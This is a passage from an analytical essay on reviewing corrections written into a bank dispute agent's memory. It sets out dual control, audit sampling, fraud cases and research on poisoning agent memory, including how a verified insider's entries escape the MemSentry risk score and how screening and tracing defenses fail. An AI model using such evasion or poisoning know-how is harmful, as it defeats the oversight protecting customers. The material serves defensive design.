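| Three people, half of misses shared | 10.1% | 4 | about 6,100 |

Even with a large common cause, adding a second person prevents nearly half of the harm. A third adds almost nothing, because an extra reviewer shrinks only the second term. About 10% of bad entries still get through, however many people the bank adds, until it addresses the common cause.

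These figures count the author as the first reviewer. By the time a harmful correction reaches the checker, the author has already missed the mistake, so the checker's chance of missing it is 0.04 / 0.2 = 20% if the misses are unrelated, and 0.11 / 0.2 = 55% if half are shared. A checker who reads "two people reviewed this" and assumes a 4% failure rate greatly underestimates this risk. If the author is dishonest, the checker is the only protection.

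The values of *m* and *b* are invented. The bank could estimate *m* by planting known mistakes among the pending corrections and counting how many its checkers approve, as long as the software keeps the planted mistakes from reaching the live agent. If two checkers reviewed each planted mistake separately, the bank could also see how often both miss the same one, which would give it some idea of *b*.

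### Three approvers at Citibank

As administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them to the lenders. In August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a debt restructuring. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), staff used a program called Flexcube, which automatically calculated the interest owed to each lender and routed the payment.

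The loan principal wasn't due for another three years. Staff intended to route it on paper to an internal "wash" account so that it would never leave the bank. Three people approved the transaction, and all three mistakenly believed that their settings in the Flexcube software would keep the principal inside. Instead, Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money as principal, along with the interest.

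Citibank discovered the error the next day and sent recall notices. It recovered about $385 million from the recipients, according to the case summary on midpage (2022). Other lenders kept roughly $500 million, and a federal district court ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

Nothing suggests that the three approvers colluded. The entry matched what each of them thought the software needed. In the formula, *b* was close to 1 for this mistake, and a fourth approver with the same training would probably have signed too. The amount sent was about 115 times the amount intended, so a check on the total leaving the bank would have caught the error without anyone needing to understand the settings.

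The Citibank case shows that three conscientious people can share one false belief, and that reading the same screen more carefully doesn't help them. Opponents of dual control can make too much of the case, though. Payments that a second or third approver stops don't end up in court, so we can learn very little from famous failures about how often the control works.

The dispute team could easily make a mistake of this kind. Two supervisors might approve a correction about furniture deliveries, believing the agent will apply it only to furniture. They may understand the bank's policy perfectly without realizing that the similarity measure also matches the correction to concert tickets and building work. They would have no reason to suspect this from reading the correction. If they saw a list of past disputes whose outcomes it changed, they would notice the concert tickets at once.

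### Shared passwords at Punjab National Bank

Dual control also fails if the second person takes no real part in the approval. Punjab National Bank, an Indian state-owned bank, announced in 2018 that staff at a Mumbai branch had issued fraudulent letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that other banks rely on when they lend to a customer. The letters went out over SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. According to Firstpost, a SWIFT transaction normally involves at least three officials: a maker, a checker and an authoriser.

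In practice, one person could fill more than one of those roles. Reuters' *PNB fraud* (2018) reports, from court documents and interviews with bank executives, that passwords let a deputy manager, and at least sometimes a junior colleague, both send and approve messages. According to The Tribune, the deputy manager told investigators that he had illegally obtained a high-level password and shared it with other employees and with directors of the customer's company. The International Chamber of Commerce reported in 2019 that he admitted issuing the letters but denied gaining from them.

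Early estimates of the alleged fraud were around $1.8 billion, but the figure grew as investigators looked further back. According to the prosecution case set out in Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), bank officials fraudulently issued 1,214 letters worth about $3.73 billion between 2011 and 2017.

The bank lacked two ordinary precautions. It normally rotated its staff, but the deputy manager stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017, and the scheme came to light only after he retired. It also hadn't linked SWIFT to its accounting software, so employees were supposed to copy each message across by hand, and a letter that nobody copied didn't appear in the books. In August 2016, India's central bank had warned banks about a similar fraud elsewhere and advised them to consider connecting the two systems and requiring a third level of authorisation for large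 transactions. Prosecutors argued that senior executives failed to act on the warning. The court discharged one of them, an executive director, in September 2025, and the prosecution accepted that he had taken no part in issuing the letters.

Connecting the systems looks more valuable than adding a third approval. A third approval does little if the same few people know all the passwords, whereas people outside the branch can see a letter that appears automatically in the accounts. In *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018), the Reserve Bank of India blamed both the conduct of employees and the failure of internal controls.

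For the correction memory, this means an approval must come from a person, not just an account. The bank can require each checker to use a personal device or fingerprint when approving a correction. It should also avoid shared "team" logins, even to cover holidays, because the approval record would no longer show who approved each correction.

Real collusion is harder to prevent. The text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* presents separation of duties only as a way to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Assigning checkers at random helps. Suppose a dishonest author has one accomplice among ten possible checkers, and the other nine miss a harmful correction 20% of the time. The correction always gets through if the author can pick the checker, but if the software picks at random, the probability falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

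The benefit disappears if the author can keep resubmitting a rejected correction. With a new random checker each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. The system therefore has to keep the history of each rejected correction, and a revised version should go back to the person who rejected it or to someone who can see their reasons. The same rule protects against an honest author who is sure that the first checker misunderstood.

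Rotation also brings in a new checker, who sees what the previous one has been approving and may ask why. Neither formula captures this benefit. In the Mumbai case, nobody was in a position to do this for seven years.

### Approval without reading

Most failures of dual control probably come from routine shortcuts rather than fraud. A senior executive at Punjab National Bank told Reuters that sharing passwords wasn't best practice, but that staff facing a rush of customers in the morning look for shortcuts and do each other's work. An accountant who had followed Indian banks for two decades said that public banks had checks and balances but didn't follow them earnestly.

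A checker of corrections would feel the same pressure, and nothing in the daily work would reward careful reading. If 8 of the month's 400 corrections are harmful, a checker who approves everything unread makes the right decision 98% of the time. The wrong approvals may not cause complaints for weeks, while a queue of pending corrections annoys colleagues the same afternoon.

The time a bank allows for checking is a fair test of whether it intends its checkers to read the corrections. Checking 400 corrections a month takes about 67 hours at ten minutes each, a little under half of one person's working time, and about 13 hours at two minutes each. A manager who allows 13 hours will get signatures without proper review, because nobody can study a list of changed disputes in two minutes.

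Software can make the habit permanent. Munirathinam's reference interface has an optional feature that tracks which kinds of change a reviewer always approves. After a set number of consistent decisions, it approves further changes of that kind automatically and records that it did so. This saves clicking and may be sensible in a personal assistant. In the dispute team, it would treat a long run of approvals as a sign of safety, even though the checker might have stopped reading. A harmful correction that resembled many harmless ones would then enter the memory without review by a second person.

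A second signature may also make the first person less careful. An author who knows someone will check her work may not bother to look up the deadline, and the checker may assume she did. If this doubles *m* to 0.4 for both people, then even if their misses are unrelated, 0.4² = 16% of bad corrections get through, not much better than the 20% with one careful person. If each person misses about 45%, two people do no better than one careful person.

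Dishonesty might spread between two people in a similar way. If both belong to a team with a target for reducing refunds, each gains from a false 90-day limit, and each can take the other's agreement as permission. They could both approve it without planning anything together, since neither has a reason to object. This is an argument against choosing both approvers from a team whose members are rewarded for meeting the same target.

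### How defenders answer

Defenders of dual control accept most of this but reply that a badly designed second review doesn't justify having none. They propose reducing *b*, the share of misses with a common cause. With *m* at 0.2, cutting *b* from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the share of bad entries that get through from 11% to 5.2%. Halving both people's miss rate while leaving *b* at 0.5 has almost the same effect, but it's hard to make everyone twice as careful.

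In one proposal, the person writing the correction works from the customer's case, while the checker could start from the written policy and the list of disputes it changes before reading the writer's explanation. An independent back office at Barings would have had a similar safeguard, a record that the trader couldn't edit. This check would quickly expose the false hotel limit, since the policy gives 120 days. It would help less with corrections that fill a gap in the policy.

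Blind re-derivation goes further by giving the checker the original dispute without the proposed correction. The checker decides what the agent should have done and writes down the general rule they would apply. The software then shows the checker's version beside the proposed correction. Hospitals face a similar choice when one nurse double-checks another's dose calculation. The second nurse can look over the figures or work out the dose again from the prescription. If she works it out again, she forms her own view before she sees the answer she is checking.

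Blind re-derivation works best for checking how broad a rule should be. Two supervisors given only the sofa case might write different rules, one about furniture and the other about goods that never arrived, and they could then usefully discuss the difference. But if each re-derivation took twenty minutes, 400 a month would take 133 hours, nearly a full-time job. Two people who learned the same wrong deadline on the same course would also derive the same wrong rule, unless the procedure made the checker cite the policy. Citibank's approvers might have failed a blind test in the same way.

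A checker from another unit is less likely to share the team's habits, its targets or its reluctance to contradict a particular supervisor. But an outside checker may lack the expertise to judge the change, which NIST expects both approvers to have. Someone from compliance, for example, may not know how merchants usually respond to disputes, and so may miss mistakes that someone on the team would spot.

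An outsider can be a better second approver than an expert colleague, even if the outsider misses more bad entries. Two colleagues who each miss 20%, with half of their misses shared, let 11% through. Replacing one of them with an outsider who misses 30%, but for entirely unrelated reasons, cuts that to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Even if the outsider missed half of all bad entries, the pair would let through 10%, still slightly better than the two colleagues. The true advantage is smaller because no real outsider is entirely independent, since everyone at the bank reads the same policies and uses the same software.

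An outside approver also needs to understand the agent. The Citibank error came from a misunderstanding of software, and a compliance officer may know even less than the dispute team about how the memory matches corrections to cases. Someone who maintains the agent might be a better second approver for a correction whose effect depends mainly on matching, and someone from compliance might be better for one that changes a deadline or a safeguard. The bank would then need two groups of checkers, both with time set aside for the work, and a rule for deciding which group reviews each correction.

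## The case for reviewing a sample of corrections

Two groups of checkers with protected time would cost the bank a good deal, and auditors would use that time differently. They seldom examine every entry in a company's accounts, but examine a sample closely and judge the rest by what they find. Under review sampling, a correction takes effect as soon as its author saves it. An auditor later examines a share of the month's corrections, and the author can't predict which.

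Checking all 400 corrections for ten minutes each takes 67 hours. In the same time, an auditor could spend 100 minutes on each of 40 corrections. That is long enough to rerun a year of disputes, look up the policy, ask the correction's author what went wrong in the original case, and read whatever else he wrote that month. Corrections also don't have to wait for her review, so the sofa correction starts helping customers the same afternoon.

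Auditors also doubt that reviewers who check all 400 corrections stay attentive when only 8 are harmful. Sampling alone doesn't change that proportion, but a shorter list makes it practical to plant mistakes to keep reviewers alert. The bank could add eight planted mistakes to a sample of 40, so that at least one entry in six has a problem to find. Full review would need about 80 planted mistakes a month to reach the same proportion.

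Sampling is much worse than full review at keeping bad corrections out, though. Suppose full review spends ten minutes on each correction and catches half of the harmful ones, while sampling spends 100 minutes on each correction it covers and catches 95% of the harmful ones among them. Full review then stops four of the month's eight harmful corrections, while the sample finds fewer than one on average. Sampling also finds them late, because by an audit at the end of the month, a typical correction has been live for about 15 days and has affected 750 disputes. So the case for sampling has to rest on what the bank learns from the few bad corrections it finds, and on whether the prospect of an audit changes how authors behave.

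### Choosing what to read

In a random sample, every correction on the auditor's list has the same chance of selection, whoever wrote it and whatever it concerns, but the sample can't include corrections missing from that list. Staff at Punjab National Bank left fraudulent letters out of its books, so an auditor could have sampled those books for seven years without drawing one. If the dispute team sampled the memory as it stands today, it would likewise miss any correction that had been deleted or that the software had merged into a broader rule. The auditor should draw from the log of changes instead, and the log should count every deletion and merge as an entry.

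A random sample can miss an author or topic by chance. If a reviewer writes only five of the 400 corrections, a sample of 40 will include none of them in 59% of months. The auditor can prevent this with stratified sampling, in which she divides the corrections into groups, for example by author, and draws some from each. She could also group them by topic, so that the sample includes the few corrections about hotels as well as the many about furniture.

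Risk-based sampling takes more corrections from the groups where a mistake would do the most harm. For the bank, these might be corrections that change a deadline or weaken a safeguard, and any that reverse many decisions when the software reruns past disputes. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as risky, and that person may have the same blind spots as the team. If the whole team thinks waiting for merchants' replies wastes time, it won't list skipping that step as a risk.

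In surprise sampling, the auditor checks on unannounced dates. If she always arrives on the last working day of the month, authors know when their work needs to be in order, and a correction that exists only from the 3rd to the 20th is gone by the time she opens the memory. An unannounced date also gives people less time to agree on an explanation. The bank can combine all of these methods by sampling at random within each group, drawing more from the risky groups, and having no fixed day for the review.

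### What forty corrections can reveal

Suppose the month has *N* corrections, of which *k* are bad, and the auditor draws *n* at random. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of different samples of *n* that she could draw. Of these, C(*N* − *k*, *n*) contain only good corrections. Every sample is equally likely, so her chance of drawing at least one bad correction is

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

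With a single bad correction, this reduces to *n*/*N*. A sample of 40 from 400 has a 10% chance of including it, and to be 95% certain of catching it the auditor would have to read 380, so sampling would save her little work. The odds improve quickly with more bad corrections. With five among the 400, a sample of 40 has a 41% chance of including at least one, and 95% certainty takes 180 readings, or 124 if there are eight.

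To catch a bad correction, the auditor has to draw it and recognise it. If there is only one, her chance of catching it is the chance of drawing it multiplied by *r*, the chance that she recognises it. If there are several, she may draw more than one and get another try, so her chance of catching at least one is slightly higher than the chance of drawing at least one multiplied by *r*. The table reuses the second approver's miss rates of 20% for a reader whose misses are independent of the author's and 55% for one who shares half of the author's misses.

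| Bad corrections among 400 | Sample of 40 includes at least one | Independent reader recognises one | Reader with shared misses recognises one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 21% |
| 8 | 57% | 49% | 31% |

The choice of reader matters about as much as the sample size. For a single bad correction, the reader with shared misses would need to examine 71 entries to match an independent reader examining 40.

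A clean sample is weak reassurance. If the auditor reads 40 of the 400 corrections and finds no bad ones, the memory could still contain as many as 27 by the usual 95% standard, even assuming she recognises every bad correction she reads. A manager who hears "we checked 40 and found nothing" should conclude only that the memory probably isn't full of bad corrections. That is useful to know, but it does very little to rule out a careful fraudster who needs only one entry.

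The bank's response to a hit matters more. Suppose five of the month's harmful corrections come from one reviewer who learned the wrong deadline in her last job. An independent auditor has a 34% chance of recognising at least one of them. If the auditor then reads everything else that reviewer wrote, she knows what to look for and will probably find the other four. This gives each of the five roughly a one-in-three chance of removal, compared with 8% if the auditor fixes only what she drew. This is the best argument for using sampling to catch honest mistakes, which often have a common source, but it works only if a finding automatically widens the search.

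Repetition also raises the chance of detection, though slowly. A reviewer who adds one harmful correction each month, with an 8% chance of discovery each time, has a 63% chance of getting caught within a year. On average, discovery takes more than twelve months. The bank should also draw part of its sample from the 2,000 corrections already in force, because a sample of this month's entries can't include last year's exception for the postal strike.

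### When the author knows the rule

The formula assumes that nobody places bad corrections to avoid the sample. That is true of honest mistakes, but a dishonest author who learns how the bank selects corrections will put the harmful one where auditors won't read it. If they read only corrections above a certain refund limit, she will keep hers below it, and if they read every tenth entry, she can time hers to fall in between. The corrections from March, April and May that loosened the evidence required for refunds would each have looked too small to include in a risk-based sample.

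Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Suppose a dishonest reviewer gains *g* from a harmful correction if nobody catches her, and loses *F* if somebody does. The bank reads a correction with probability *p* and recognises the problem with probability *r*. She does better by staying honest if

pr × F > (1 − pr) × g, or equivalently pr > g / (g + F)

If the correction would earn her $5,000 in favours, and discovery would cost her $95,000 through the loss of her job and perhaps a prosecution, the threshold is 5%. With *r* at 0.8, the bank has to read only 6.25% of corrections to reach that threshold. A 10% sample would usually miss her correction, but it would still make the fraud a bad bet, which can be enough to stop her writing it.

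If the correction is worth $20,000 to her, the threshold rises to 17.4% and the bank has to read about 22%, so a flat 10% sample no longer deters her. Suppose only 100 of the month's 400 corrections touch a deadline or a safeguard and could earn that much, while the other 300 could earn at most $5,000. Reading 22 of the 100 and 19 of the 300 would deter fraud in both groups with 41 checks, one more than the flat sample. The general advice from such games is to check most often where cheating is most profitable, keep the rate above zero everywhere, and pick the individual corrections at random. The bank can safely publish the rates, but it must keep the selection secret.

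Inspection games also explain why audit programmes tend to shrink. Suppose a check costs $100 of an auditor's time, and catching a harmful correction saves $10,000. Once fewer than 1.25% of corrections are harmful, the average check costs more than it saves, so a manager watching the budget will want fewer checks. Dishonest authors then notice the drop in checks and start submitting harmful corrections again. The bank does better if it commits to a sampling rate in advance and keeps to it through many months in which checks find nothing harmful, even though each check then looks like a waste of money.

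None of this deters a reviewer who is leaving next week, or one who feels sure that the auditor wouldn't understand her correction. Deterrence depends on her own estimate of *r*. The calculation doesn't apply to someone who believes her false deadline is true, though she might look it up more often if she expects questions.

### One currency option at Allfirst

John Rusnak was a currency trader at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. He entered options that didn't exist, which made his real positions look hedged. The fraud was discovered in February 2002, and the boards of the two banks commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Wachtell Lipton and the consultancy Promontory. Their *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), often known as the Ludwig report, found that Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade with the other party,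 but the back office didn't confirm all of Rusnak's.

Internal auditors twice had a chance to notice the bogus trades. In 1999 they sampled none of Rusnak's transactions to see whether anyone had confirmed them. In August 2000 they sampled 25 transactions from the treasury, but only one was a currency option, and it was genuine. About half of the 63 currency options on the books at the time were bogus.

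The Allfirst audit is an especially clear argument for stratified sampling. The auditors sampled 25 transactions, but only one was an option, which gave them about a 50% chance of finding a bogus one. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory calculate that one more option would have raised that chance to about 75%, two more to about 86%, and four more to over 95%. Most of the other transactions in the sample were exchange-traded products with little risk of a false confirmation, and the auditors could have replaced four of them with options at hardly any extra cost.

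Auditors can't expect such odds in the dispute team. Five draws almost always include a bad entry when half of the group is bad, but only about 10% of the time when 2% is bad. The Allfirst figures apply here only if harmful corrections cluster in a small group, such as one reviewer's exceptions for a few merchants, and the auditors have divided the corrections finely enough to isolate that group.

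Events outside the sample reflect less well on auditors. In July 2000 a risk analyst learned that the daily exchange rates used to check Rusnak's trading passed through his computer. She wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." A colleague told her that Allfirst wouldn't pay $10,000 for a separate data feed. In spring 2001 she obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, were routed through his computer. The bank didn't begin using an independent source until that October. Even then, nobody checked whether he had altered past rates.

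The internal auditors were reassured that his rates matched independent ones at the time of the repair. Later investigators found that he had been manipulating the rates but seems to have stopped in April 2001, around the time the analyst obtained the spreadsheet. An insider who sees an inspection coming can make the current records look clean, so an auditor at the bank who has doubts about a reviewer should read old versions of that reviewer's corrections as well as the current ones.

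Even if Allfirst's auditors had sampled a bogus option, they weren't well placed to recognise it. At most two people audited the whole treasury full-time, and neither had a background in trading. A vice president in the back office suggested telling the auditors about the difficulties in confirming trades, but no one did. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory describe the audit and risk staff as too deferential to the people they checked, who at times bullied them. The investigators had only thirty days and never spoke to Rusnak, so parts of their account are provisional. But the figures on what the auditors sampled don't depend on his account.

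### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

Société Générale had the opposite problem, because its staff repeatedly found irregularities. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank, made enormous bets on share indices and hid them behind fictitious trades. The bank discovered his positions in January 2008 and lost €4.9 billion overall after closing them. *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inquiry, lists the email exchanges in which control staff had raised an anomaly in his trades. It counts 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, 25 indirectly linked and 10 with no established link.

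Staff mostly followed their procedures. When they noticed a discrepancy, they asked Kerviel about it and closed the matter once he gave an explanation or cancelled the trade. The procedures didn't tell them to verify his answers or inform a superior, and few did so unprompted. One employee raised seven of the ten alerts about mismatches between the trading and processing systems. Kerviel forged seven emails to support some of his answers. In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex asked the bank about his trading and mentioned purchases of 6,000 index contracts in two hours. The bank relied on Kerviel's own explanations in its reply.

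In the terms of the formula, Société Générale drew a bad entry at least 39 times and recognised none of them as fraud. If each alert had independently had even a one-in-ten chance of exposing the fraud, all 39 would have failed only 1.6% of the time. But the alerts weren't independent, because different people kept putting their questions to Kerviel and accepting his answers, so reviewing a larger sample would have meant sending him more questions.

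The 39 alerts look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. The inquiry picked them out from the routine work of a middle office that was short of staff while trading volumes doubled. Kerviel also varied his fictitious trades so that he had to deal with the same people less often. He may also have had help. In February, Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) found no evidence of an accomplice. By May the inquiry had found indications that a trading assistant, who had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, was complicit, but it left that for the courts to decide. If the assistant was complicit, some of the reassurance that control staff received came from a person whose job was to check Kerviel.

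The governor of the Bank of France also complained, in Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*, that the controls which did work had no appropriate follow-up. Seventeen checks of Société Générale in 2006 and 2007 had led to general recommendations that didn't address the products Kerviel used. Among other remedies, Société Générale promised to get alerts to the right level of management.

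On the dispute team, an auditor who questions a correction shouldn't accept its author's explanation as sufficient. Like a second approver, she needs evidence the author doesn't control, such as the written policy or the merchant's records. She should also file every query under the author's name, including those that seemed to have innocent answers, because ten small queries about different corrections look harmless until somebody sees that they all concern one person.

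Kerviel also knew that staff checked certain accounting adjustments only at the end of the month, so he entered large ones between checks to conceal his profits. He cancelled fictitious trades before anyone was due to confirm them, and no control covered cancelled or modified trades. A harmful correction that its author deletes after two weeks would escape the bank's notice in the same way, unless the auditors draw their sample from the log.

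Compulsory holidays work like a surprise audit, because a colleague takes over the job and sees things the usual holder would rather hide. US banks have a guideline that traders should not trade for two weeks a year, but Allfirst let Rusnak trade while on vacation. Kerviel's managers raised his reluctance to take time off four times, without effect. The bank could suspend each reviewer's access for two weeks a year and have the replacement sample the absent reviewer's corrections.

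### Letting software choose the sample

Software that picks out suspicious corrections could help a great deal in catching honest mistakes. Suppose eight of a month's 400 corrections are harmful, and a classifier flags 72% of harmful corrections and 10% of good ones. The auditor would then have about 45 flagged corrections to review, and nearly six of them would be harmful. A random sample of the same size would contain about one harmful correction.

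The 72% figure comes from tests of MemSentry, a system for which Roy and Basu count malicious insiders among the attackers. It examines each proposed memory entry and accepts it, holds it for human review or quarantines it. They tested it on 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4, trying four classifiers for judging an entry's content. After training on 700 scenarios, the best classifier correctly held 72% of the cases that needed review in the other 300, and the worst held 22%. Every version quarantined all the attacks from unverified outsiders, but the system does this by rule, whatever the entry contains, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the classifiers judge content.

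Insiders fared very differently. In a separate test, Roy and Basu ran all the scenarios as if one verified insider had submitted them, and MemSentry never quarantined an entry. The reason lies in its risk score:

R = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30s + 0.20a + 0.15d + 0.10w

Here *T* is trust in the source, *s* is the apparent danger of the content, *a* is the share of affected components that the author has no permission to touch (weighted by importance), *d* is the projected damage to security, and *w* is the share of the whole system affected. All of them run from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 triggers quarantine. A verified insider has *T* = 1, so the first term disappears, and so does the projected damage, because the model multiplies it by 1 − *T*. The remaining terms add up to at most 0.60.

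Roy and Basu reply that this is deliberate. They want dangerous entries from trusted insiders to go to a person, which they call a "fail-to-review" policy. The principle is sensible, because the bank wouldn't want software to lock out a supervisor who is correcting a real error, and a colleague can ask her what she meant. But the policy protects customers only if the entries reach a colleague, and whether they did depended heavily on the classifier and on how much access the insider had.

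For an insider without permission to touch any component, MemSentry held every entry that needed review. It also held every harmless entry, so this result doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. As the insider's permissions grew, it let more through. When the insider had full authorisation, it held 91% of the entries that needed review with the best classifier, and 66.7%, 13.3% and 2.7% with the others. So the people with the most access could face the least review. The higher figures may also be inflated, because the test scenarios included the 700 used for training.

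Roy and Basu also wrote ten pairs of nearly identical entries that call for different decisions. In one pair, an engineer asks the system to remember a new importance rating for a server, and the entries differ only in whether the server's owner has approved it. No classifier got both halves right in more than three of the ten pairs. The classifier that had done best elsewhere held 19 of the 20 entries, and the one that had done worst accepted 19. Two of the 20 were dangerous enough to deserve quarantine, and two of the four classifiers led MemSentry to accept both without human review. That undercuts the authors' reply, although ten pairs are too few to give a reliable error rate.

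At the bank, everyone who can write a correction is a verified insider with permission to do so. A score based on trust and permissions can't distinguish between them, so only the wording is left to separate a false correction from a true one. The false hotel rule and a true one might differ by a single number. Software would do better to use the rerun on past disputes to select corrections by what they change. It could pick those that reverse the most decisions, move the most money, or favour the same few cardholders.

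Software that scores one correction at a time can still miss harm that builds up over several, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns. The auditor could address this by sampling authors as well as individual corrections, and reading three months of each sampled author's corrections in a single sitting.

She should also keep part of the sample random. If software picks 20 of her 40 and the other 20 are drawn at random from the remaining 380, a harmful correction that fools the software still has about a 5% chance of being picked. The random half is also the only way for the bank to find out what the software misses. Without it, if the software never flagged a certain kind of correction, it would look as if no such corrections existed.

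### Screening entries and tracing harm

Automated screening does better in tests where the attacker is an outsider. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested a prototype memory against 360 poisoning attacks of six kinds, placing the harmful entries directly in the memory's input. Without screening, the agent's answers resisted 40% of the attacks. When a language model screened entries before storage, resistance rose to 85%. Screening at recall gave 82%, and screening at both points gave 89%.

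Using both screens gives only a small gain over using one, which suggests that they miss many of the same entries. Storage screening alone cut the share of successful attacks from 60% to 15%, and recall screening alone cut it to about 18%. Together they cut it to 11%, compared with the 4% to 5% that would have remained if their misses had been unrelated.

Goel and colleagues call content malicious when it comes from a source without authority over the memory and aims to steer the agent against its user. By that definition, a reviewer's harmful correction isn't malicious, because she has authority over the memory. They also studied only private memories that belong to one person. We can therefore infer little from the 89% about a supervisor at the bank. Screening can also remove content that should be kept. In another test, where the same kind of filter enforced users' instructions about what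 not to keep, the memory lost about 16% of the facts it was allowed to keep. A filter that lost corrections at that rate would discard more than 60 a month, and the sofa correction could easily be one of them.

Other software investigates harm that someone has already noticed. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the memory entries responsible for a bad answer. It removes the entries that the agent retrieved in that case, one at a time, and reruns the case each time to see whether the answer improves. It also compares every entry in the memory with similar ones to look for contradictions. It then ranks the suspects by a weighted sum of the scores from these two tests, and the auditor deletes those at the top.

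The attacker in these tests is an ordinary user who plants false records through normal conversation. With GPT-4o, the method cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% on a question-answering task, and from 83.3% to 0% on a shopping task where the attacker tried to make the agent buy a chosen product. Deleting the same number of entries at random didn't help. With only one of the two scores, between 32% and 48% of the attacks still succeeded. The 0% results probably overstate how well the method works, since they use the weighting that did best on those same tasks. With other weightings, 29% to 43% of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded.

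This would be useful to the bank alongside sampling. If a customer complains that the agent refused her hotel claim on day 100, the software can remove each retrieved correction in turn until the agent no longer refuses the claim. The software needs a record of what the agent retrieved, or a way to reconstruct it. It also needs a complaint, and a customer who doesn't know that she had 120 days won't make one. A random sample can include harmful corrections that nobody has complained about.

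The comparison with similar entries may work less well on corrections than on the records in these tests. A false 90-day limit would clash with neighbouring entries that say 120, which is the kind of conflict the method is designed to detect. But a good correction often clashes with its neighbours too, because its purpose is to overturn what the agent did before. A person would therefore have to review the entries the software flagged, and would face the same kind of close call as the original approver.

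Removing one entry at a time also fails when several support each other. Taking out only one of the corrections from March, April and May might not change the agent's decision. Tan and colleagues saw a similar problem as they poisoned more of the memory. In the question-answering task, the method still removed the attack completely when 20% of entries were poisoned, but at 25% the attack succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o. In the shopping task, the method no longer helped at 24%. An insider at the bank would need about 500 harmful corrections to make up a quarter of the whole memory, but perhaps only three to make up a quarter of the dozen that deal with hotels. Tan and colleagues suggest that returning to an earlier state may work better than searching for single entries once a memory is this heavily poisoned.

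## The case for making corrections reversible

Some harmful corrections will get past any review. With two reviewers who share half of their misses, 4.4 a month still reached the invented bank's memory, and adding more reviewers barely lowered that number. Supporters of reversible memory conclude that the bank should put more effort into removing bad corrections quickly and repairing as much of the harm as it can.

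A rough formula shows the appeal. If *k* harmful corrections enter in a month, each affects *a* disputes a day and stays live for *t* days, and the bank later puts right a share *u* of those disputes, then the number of disputes left wrong is

D = k × a × t × (1 − u)

If 4.4 corrections each affect 50 disputes a day for thirty days and none of the disputes are repaired, *D* is 6,600. If the bank instead removes each correction after ten days and fixes 80% of the affected disputes, *D* falls to 440. To get the same result through review alone, the bank's reviewers could miss only 0.7% of bad drafts, compared with 11% in the earlier example.

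The weak point is *t*, because most of that time passes before anyone notices a problem, and being able to undo a correction doesn't shorten that delay. The fraud at Punjab National Bank ran for years before anyone had a reason to undo anything.

Once someone notices, the bank has to remove the entry, repair whatever the software derived from it, and deal with the decisions the agent has already made. Current software is much better at removing entries than at the other two tasks.

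### Checking results instead of proposals

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the general case in *GoEX* for being able to undo what an AI agent does. People who supervise an agent usually check what it proposes before it acts, for example by reading the code it has written. Patil and colleagues think that checking the result is often easier, and that people can wait for it if they are able to undo it.

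If an action can be undone, the software first saves what it needs to reverse it, such as a local copy of an email the agent is about to delete. Saving every state would take a lot of resources, so the software can group related actions and save one checkpoint per group. A user can also make a task all-or-nothing, so that a failure at any step returns the system to where it started. If an action can't be undone, the software limits the damage it could do. For example, an email can only be unsent for a short time, so a user might let the agent read messages but not send them.

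Part of this argument carries over to corrections. An approver who reads a rule about hotel bookings has to imagine which customers it will affect, whereas once a claim is refused on day 100, anyone can check the refusal against the policy. But the user in GoEX asked for the task and sees how it turned out. At the bank, the result goes to a customer who doesn't know the policy, and the reviewer who wrote the correction may never see it. Patil and colleagues recognise that feedback can arrive late, and that a system may by then have done more work that depends on the error. This is normal in a correction memory, so the bank needs more than a saved copy of the old entry.

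### Removing the entry

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent that it was wrong, but this fails while the bad entry stays in memory. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, planted entries that made agents choose a risky tool over a safe one, then corrected the agents in the same conversation. In all six combinations of three models and two software frameworks, the agents chose the risky tool again every time a later task retrieved the entry. Agents with clean memories never chose it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may retain a correction made in conversation better. Still, a supervisor who tells the agent that hotel customers have 120 days may fix only the current dispute, and the next hotel dispute will retrieve the 90-day rule again.

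She could instead ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSecBench* with 310 cases from office work, daily life, and coding and science. In each case, an ordinary task carried harmful content into the agent's memory. The researchers then asked the agent in neutral terms to repair the memory, but did not tell it which entry was bad. They ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model.

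Where harmful content had got into memory, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3% of the time on average, but they kept all the good memories they were supposed to keep only 62.5% of the time. They managed both in 56.1% of cases, so in about 30% of cases they dealt with the harmful content but lost good memories too. At the bank, a clean-up of false deadlines could easily delete the sofa correction as well.

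Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, the agent managed both in 93% of cases under one agent program and 24% under another. The bank would have to test its own combination, because the result can't be predicted from the model or the memory product alone. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, and most of the outcomes were judged by a language model that agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

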